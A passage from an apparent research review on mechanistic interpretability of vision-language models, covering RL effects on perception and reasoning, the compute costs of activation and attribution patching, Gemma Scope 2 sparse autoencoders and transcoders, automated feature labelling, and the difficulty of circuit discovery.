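They then copied the middle and late thirds of the trained layers into the earlier checkpoints. Alignment rose by 3–5 points and text-only reasoning by 1–4. They take this as evidence that the useful changes are in those layers. But in one recipe, copying only the early third raised alignment by 10 points and reasoning by 19. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests tests of about 100 questions, so many of these differences may be noise.

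Their claim that the late layers must change is weaker still. When they froze those layers during training, alignment still rose from 21% to 27% and reasoning from 26% to 34%. Ordinary training raised them to 29% and 34%.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception when training started from supervised checkpoints with matched accuracy on both. The paper suggests this is because the reward for the final answer correlated more strongly with correct reasoning than with correct perception. A model that reads a chart correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake gets no reward for the reading, so the signal for perception is noisy.

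Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, estimated what limits four VLMs on 17 benchmarks. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model could answer correctly when given a stronger model's description of the image, written without seeing the question. They then checked whether the stronger model could answer correctly from the weaker model's description. The share of errors the first change fixes is the perceptual headroom, and the share the second fixes is the reasoning headroom.

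Reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks where better perception had more room to improve results, and more where better reasoning could fix a larger share of the recoverable errors. This fits the view that it mainly improves reasoning. But a stronger model's description may include conclusions, such as which bar in a chart is highest, as well as observations, and the method would count the help from those conclusions as perception. The trend across benchmarks also can't show which part of the model changed.

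Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reward changing visual attention only indirectly, through its effect on the output. That is true of every weight in the model, including those used for reasoning, so it can't explain the imbalance by itself. Results from their training method, GRAD, are more informative. GRAD trains the model to attend to the image in its weaker attempts as it did in its best answer to the same question. This improved results at two model sizes on seven benchmarks, so ordinary reinforcement learning seems to miss some useful changes in attention.

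### Swapping the encoder

The most direct test would exchange parts between checkpoints. A researcher would train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, confirm that the encoder's weights changed, and build all four combinations of old and new parts:

| Encoder | Language model | If only the encoder improved | If only its use improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |
| New | Old | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
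| Old | New | Low accuracy | High accuracy |
| New | New | High accuracy | High accuracy |

The researcher would also need to swap the connector separately, since a change there could produce an improvement that seems to come from the encoder. If both mixed models did badly, the parts had probably adapted to each other, and the language model from before reinforcement learning might be unable to use a better encoder's output properly. The researcher could then use the method of Song and colleagues, freezing each encoder and training a fresh language model on it. The comparison should include the encoder from just before reinforcement learning, which they left out of their experiments.

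Repeating the training with the vision encoder frozen from the start would show whether the encoder has to change for the model to improve. The answer may vary between tasks. In supervised training for robot control, *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that freezing the encoder greatly reduces performance, while *MAPS* (2025) finds that freezing it generally helps.

The attention explanation needs a separate test, which could use the same bias in reverse. A researcher would add a negative bias to the GRPO-trained model, set in each layer so that attention to the image returns to its level before training. If the improvement on image questions disappeared, the shift in attention would be necessary for it, but if most of the improvement survived, the cause would be elsewhere in the model.

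## Whether the tools can be scaled up

Following a mechanism across many images, long answers and a whole training run multiplies the cost of every experiment. Agarwal argues that interpreting frontier models is already so expensive that only industrial laboratories can do it and the results are hard to reproduce. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

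Whether better engineering could close that gap depends on what sets the limit. The resources needed to run the model, store its activations, train dictionaries and label features grow at different rates. Approximations reduce some of these requirements but introduce errors. More computing power also doesn't give outside researchers access to the weights of a closed model.

### The cost of patching everything

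Suppose a researcher gives Gemma 3 4B a photograph and a 44-token question, which makes 300 tokens with the 256 visual ones. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes one forward pass per patch:

| What the researcher patches | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|
| 34 layers × 300 positions | 10,200 |
| The same at 11 checkpoints | 112,200 |
| One checkpoint, with four times as many visual tokens (1,068 positions) | 36,312 |
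| Each of the 8 attention heads per layer, at 300 positions | 81,600 |
| Each of the 10,240 MLP neurons per layer, at 300 positions | 104,448,000 |

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 trillion operations here. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 400 trillion per second, so one pass takes about 6 milliseconds. At that rate, the first row takes a minute and the second takes 11 minutes. Patching every neuron for a single input takes a week.

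These estimates are optimistic because they ignore software overhead. But even if the experiment ran ten times slower than estimated, a university group could patch every layer and position for 100 photographs at 11 checkpoints in about eight days on one chip. At this level of detail, computing power isn't a serious obstacle for a model of this size.

Computation becomes an obstacle as images get more detailed. Extra visual tokens add positions to patch and make each pass longer, so going from 300 to 1,068 tokens takes about 13 times as much computation. An experiment that takes one minute with 300 tokens would take two days with the roughly 16,000 that some models use for a 4K image. Larger models also need more passes and more computation per pass. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so it needs nearly twice as many passes, and each takes almost seven times as much computation.

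A researcher can avoid much of this by first patching large blocks, such as all the tokens on the bus across five layers, and then dividing only the blocks that matter. This approach could miss two parts of a block whose effects cancel out.

### Storing activations or computing them again

Saving the residual stream at the 256 visual positions takes

$$256 \times 2{,}560 \times 34 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 45 \text{ MB}$$

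per image, with two bytes for each 16-bit number. A million images take 45 terabytes, and 11 checkpoints of the same images take about 490.

But researchers can delete each batch of activations after using it and recompute it if needed. Running the language model on a million images again would take under two hours on an H100 at the speed assumed above, or several hours if the image encoder has to run too. Storing the activations is more useful when training many dictionaries on them, because the model then runs only once.

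### Estimating all the patches at once

Patching individual neurons needs a different approach. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from the slope of the score. Let $L(a)$ be the score, for example the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", as a function of one activation $a$. If $a'$ is the same activation in the corrupted run, the exact effect of patching it into the clean run is

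$$I = L(a') - L(a)$$

For a small change, the score follows its tangent closely:

$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a'-a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Subtracting $L(a)$ from both sides gives the estimate:

$$\hat I = (a'-a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

If an activation falls from 2 to 1 and the slope is 1.5, for example, the estimated effect is −1.5.

One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives every $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass from the score gives the slope for every activation. These three passes cover all 104 million neuron patches in the table. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each checkpoint takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, and 11 checkpoints take about 44.

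The saving matters even more in larger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron patches for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a text-only model with 70 billion parameters.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The tangent is a poor guide when the score curves sharply between the two inputs. Suppose an attention head chooses between a red bus and a yellow taxi, and $s$ measures how much better the bus matches its query. The head's attention weight on the bus is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the score is $4\sigma(s)$. Here are two patches that lower $s$ by 12:

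| $s$ in the clean run | $s$ in the corrupted run | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6 | −3.98 | −0.12 |
| 0 | −12 | −2.00 | −12.00 |

In the first row, the head already gives the bus nearly all of its attention, so a slight change in $s$ has almost no effect. The slope is therefore close to zero, and the estimate is only 3% of the real effect. In the second row, the slope is steep at the starting point, and the estimate is six times too large.

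Overestimates usually do less harm than underestimates. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components, then measure the exact effect of patching the highest-ranked ones, which exposes any overestimates. An important component with an estimate near zero never gets this check, so the researcher may never learn that it matters.

AtP\*, a version by Kramár and colleagues, corrects two causes of such misses. For attention queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the network. In the first row, the weight falls by 0.995 and the score changes by 4 for each unit of weight, so the corrected estimate is −3.98. This correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

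The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component lowers the score by 2.0 directly and raises it by 1.6 through later layers, for a true effect of −0.4. If the estimate overstates the 1.6 by a quarter, the total is zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When it blocks a layer that carries the +1.6, the −2.0 is no longer cancelled. In Gemma 3 4B, this would take 34 backward passes, still far fewer than exact patching needs.

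More recent methods use exact patches to correct the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. They patched a small, representative sample of components exactly, then shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their 256 exact patches per layer on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

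Even the largest of these reductions leaves about three quarters of the error. Zhang and colleagues achieved larger reductions when estimating a component's average effect over many prompts of the same kind, because each component's error tended to recur. On prompts that ask for a fact, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in these averages by 75–79%. They project that within a few thousand prompts, this correction would save more computation than it requires.

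The single-prompt method also worked in a 32-billion-parameter model, so model size alone doesn't seem to make the estimates useless. But all of these experiments used text. A component's error may not recur as reliably across photographs, since two pictures of a bus can differ far more than two sentences built from the same template.

Batra and colleagues applied attribution patching to VLMs and calculated the slope at both ends, once with the original visual tokens and once with an average vector in their place. Both versions identified largely the same heads as most important. This check is sensible but can't detect every failure. In the first row of the bus example, the curve is equally flat at both ends, so both estimates give the same wrong value, −0.12. Exact patching is more reliable, and since it takes only minutes for every layer and position, a researcher could use it to measure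 the errors at visual tokens directly.

Better estimates of individual patches' effects still don't guarantee a good circuit. If two heads can each replace the other, for example, both will rank low even with perfect estimates. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own results, accurate individual effects don't show that a group of components accounts for the behaviour.

### Large open dictionaries

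Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are harder to scale than patching because someone has to train them first. The largest open collection for a model family that includes VLMs is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameter versions of Gemma 3.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for three locations in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) and transcoders for every MLP. Each comes in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and two levels of sparsity. The transcoders also come with and without a direct linear connection from input to output, which lets the features mainly represent the nonlinear part of the MLP. Together, these variants make 20 dictionaries per layer. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and the collection covers both its pretrained and chat versions,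 so this model alone has 1,360 dictionaries, not counting the extra ones for four selected layers.

A dictionary with 262,144 features for a layer of width 2,560 has about 1.3 billion parameters, a third as many as Gemma 3 4B. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running a model, so without shortcuts, training this one dictionary takes about as much computation as running the whole model on the same text.

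Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data. By the calculation above, that much storage could hold Gemma 3 4B's visual activations for nearly 2.5 billion images. The announcement doesn't give the computing time.

A university group would struggle to repeat this work, but anyone can download the finished dictionaries. The strongest argument that scaling is an engineering problem is that one organisation pays for the training once, and other researchers pay only to use or adapt the result.

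Adapting a dictionary also takes less compute than training a new one. McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries for the chat models by continuing from those for the pretrained models, much as Batra and colleagues did for VLMs. They also used single-layer dictionaries to initialize dictionaries that span several layers. Joining the single-layer dictionaries produced many copies of the same concept, so when they picked a feature from an early layer, they ruled out the most similar features in later layers. The features' directions changed fairly little during training, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries already contained much of what the larger dictionary needed.

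The same approach could work across a training run, with each checkpoint's dictionary starting from the previous one. This would save computation and keep the numbering of features consistent. But a dictionary that starts from old features may adapt them to represent something new, so researchers would also need to train a few dictionaries from scratch as a check.

### Dictionaries trained without images

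Gemma Scope 2 covers three models that accept images, the 4B, 12B and 27B versions. McDougall and colleagues trained its dictionaries on ordinary text and then on chat conversations, without any images, so its features may not describe what happens at the models' visual tokens.

Some evidence suggests that dictionaries trained on text can also work on images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that also accepts images. Some features also responded to photographs, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This is one of the few published studies in which a developer examined how a large commercial model represents images. However, examples of features that respond correctly don't show how much visual information the dictionary misses.

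Results from open models give more reason for caution. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* found that the text dictionaries of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not fit visual tokens after ordinary connector training. Gemma 3 may behave differently because its language model saw images during pretraining. A researcher could test this by running the 27B model on a few thousand photographs and measuring the fraction of variance unexplained separately at visual and text positions. If the error were high at visual positions, continuing to train the text dictionaries on images would probably take much less compute than building new ones.

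Cross-layer transcoders could reduce the near-duplicate visual features that Yang and colleagues found, but Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models, neither of which accepts images. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. A full version needs 1,953 decoder matrices for the 27B model's 62 layers, compared with 595 for the 4B model. McDougall and colleagues made computation grow roughly linearly by skipping inactive features, and they split the parameters across many devices, but the memory requirement remains.

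Small dictionaries are much easier to produce. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained more than 520 SAEs across five vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions. Each SAE trained for 100 passes over only 500,000 activations from about 10,000 runs of the model. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, using synthetic images. Dictionaries like these may be good enough for a narrow task, but a feature that looks specific to buses in a small set of images could respond to any large vehicle.

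### Labelling features automatically

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled directions. Labeling all 5.6 million features in Yang and colleagues' transcoders would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work at one minute per feature.

Yang and colleagues avoided most of this work by analysing only the features in the graph they were studying, usually fewer than 2,000. At a minute each, 2,000 features take about 33 hours. Analysing features on demand also avoids storing activation records for millions of features that never appear in a graph, but the analysis has to be repeated for each new set of features.

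Language models can do much of the labelling. In McDougall and colleagues' method, a model reads passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, then writes an explanation. It is then given the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The explanation scores higher when these predictions are more accurate. On the pretrained Gemma 3 1B, frequently active features got slightly lower scores than rarer ones.

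Batra and colleagues used a similar method for VLM features, with GPT-4o-mini as the labelling model and a light check by hand. They scored each label by its F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of predicted activations that are correct, and $R$ is the share of real activations that the label predicts. Suppose 10 of 20 pictures activate a feature. If the label predicts 10 activations and 8 are correct, $P$, $R$ and the F1 are all 0.8. One LLaVA-MORE feature got this F1 with the label "facing direction relations".

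A label's score depends heavily on the pictures that don't activate the feature. If a bus feature's test set contains ten buses and ten plates of food, the label "vehicles" gets a perfect 1.0 even though it is too broad. Replacing the food with taxis and lorries would expose the mistake. Automated labelling therefore needs difficult counterexamples, which another model could search for or generate.

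A good score also shows only what activates a feature. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from explaining the feature's downstream effects, which requires an intervention. For example, two features could both respond to buses, but one could make the model more likely to write "bus" while the other makes it less likely to write "lorry".

Researchers can also automate interventions if they have a way to score the results. Batra and colleagues tested 1,061 candidate safety features in PaliGemma 2 by removing each one and having another model judge the answers. On average, the share of successful attacks fell by 9.7 points, while accuracy on general questions about images barely changed. The procedure needed only existing test questions and computing time.

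Automation is therefore a good answer to the complaint that labelling takes too many people, at least for behaviours with a clear test. Yang and colleagues consider current automatic methods too expensive for their graphs, and they regard circuits built by experts as the most accurate. The cost will probably fall as labelling models get cheaper. Deciding which features belong together in a circuit is harder to automate, because there is often no way to test whether a grouping is right.

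### Whether finding circuits is inherently hard

Some objections would remain even with much more computing power. Faster chips would make little difference to the search for the smallest circuit because there are so many possible combinations. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 272 attention heads, and there are about $10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 of them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study this kind of difficulty in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). A hardness result in computer science normally means that, under widely accepted assumptions, no fast algorithm can solve every case of a problem. The cases researchers care about may still be easier.

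Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a smaller part of a circuit would work just as well as the whole. A circuit with 20 heads has about a million subsets, and testing them all on one prompt takes less than two hours at 6 milliseconds each, but doing the same for a circuit with 40 heads would take about 200 years.

But if removing a head never improved the circuit's score, the researcher would need only 40 tests instead of a trillion, one for each version with a single head missing. If any smaller subset passed the test, adding heads back would not make it fail, so at least one of those 40 versions would also pass. Real models don't satisfy this condition perfectly, since some heads make the correct answer less likely. Still, the example shows how structure in a network can make a problem manageable even when its worst case is hard.

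Researchers also rarely need the smallest possible circuit. They usually rank components, add them in order and stop when the circuit performs well enough on new prompts. This is fast and often works, but it can miss smaller circuits. The image circuits in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, for example, contained 15% of components on average, which is an upper limit on the average size of the smallest circuits that would perform well enough.

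So a small circuit counts against Agarwal's claim about distributed pathways, however the researcher found it, but a large one could mean either that the model spreads the computation widely or that the search missed a smaller circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Its methods could help distinguish between these possibilities if they work on large models.

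### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Another objection is that several circuits may fit the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that different ways of analysing a behaviour can produce distinct circuit descriptions. Circuit discovery also usually assumes that each component performs one operation, and researchers often have to specify the algorithm in advance. If a model recognises the overall pattern of a group of buses without counting them, a search for how it counts may never reveal this.

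Dictionaries loosen the second restriction because they find candidate features without anyone specifying them in advance, but they have a similar problem. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, whose title states its finding. If a different random starting point produces different features, no single dictionary is a complete inventory of the model's concepts.

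McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and that nobody has a good measure of how much they miss. They also see no consensus on what makes one SAE's dictionary of features better than another's. Researchers can therefore keep making dictionaries larger without knowing when they are large enough.

For circuit tracing, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that researchers may prefer transcoders with 16,000 features to those with 262,000, because circuit work on larger models takes a lot of computation. But the smaller transcoders may miss the features that explain the model's answer.

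How much instability matters depends on what the researcher claims. If removing a spatial feature lowers accuracy on spatial questions and doesn't change other answers, the feature's direction affects the model's behaviour, even if another dictionary would have divided the space differently. Batra and colleagues' spatial features were also unusually stable between training runs. But instability is a serious problem for claims that depend on the whole dictionary, such as that a model has no feature for six fingers, or that 3% of its features rotated during visual training.

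Training a dictionary more than once can reveal some of these problems. At four layers of each model, Gemma Scope 2 includes extra copies of some dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so researchers can check whether a feature appears again. They could treat a feature that appears in every copy as much better established than one that appears once, then test both with interventions. They still wouldn't find a feature that all the copies miss.

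Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in the same announcement that it has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it hopes the new collection will be useful. The decision shows that a well-resourced team doesn't consider building better dictionaries the most promising use of its time. It's weak evidence about what the existing dictionaries can do, and the technical paper still lists debugging and circuit analysis among the uses its authors find exciting.

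### How large the analysed models are

In published work on VLMs, the most detailed tools have been used on the smallest models. The table lists some of the largest examples, though a few tools may have been used on larger models.

| Method | Model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Switching whole layers on and off | Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | Palacios and colleagues |
| Removing the image during an answer | QVQ-72B-Preview | Sun and colleagues |
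| Swapping image features between entry points | Qwen3-VL-32B | Du and colleagues |
| Finding circuits by attribution patching | Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B | *Same Task, Different Circuits* |
| Training SAEs on the language model's activations for image inputs | LLaVA-MORE and Qwen3-VL-8B, about 8 billion | Batra and colleagues; *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* |
| Tracing attribution graphs | Gemma 3 4B | Yang and colleagues; Damianos and colleagues |

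Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet is hard to place in this table because Anthropic has not published the model's size and the SAEs were trained only on text. The work shows that a developer can train SAEs on a large commercial model. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment without the model's weights, and they can't find out when a feature formed without checkpoints from training. Better algorithms won't change this, but developers could change it by releasing more checkpoints or giving outside researchers supervised access.

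For open models, the next step in size looks feasible. If Yang and colleagues' computing time rises in proportion to the number of parameters, a graph with the same number of features would take a little over two hours in Gemma 3 27B instead of 20 minutes, and finding examples for 1,000 features would take about 135 GPU-hours instead of 20. Google DeepMind has already trained transcoders on text for every layer of that model. Researchers would need to show that these transcoders reconstruct a photograph's visual tokens before trusting such a graph for a question about the photograph.
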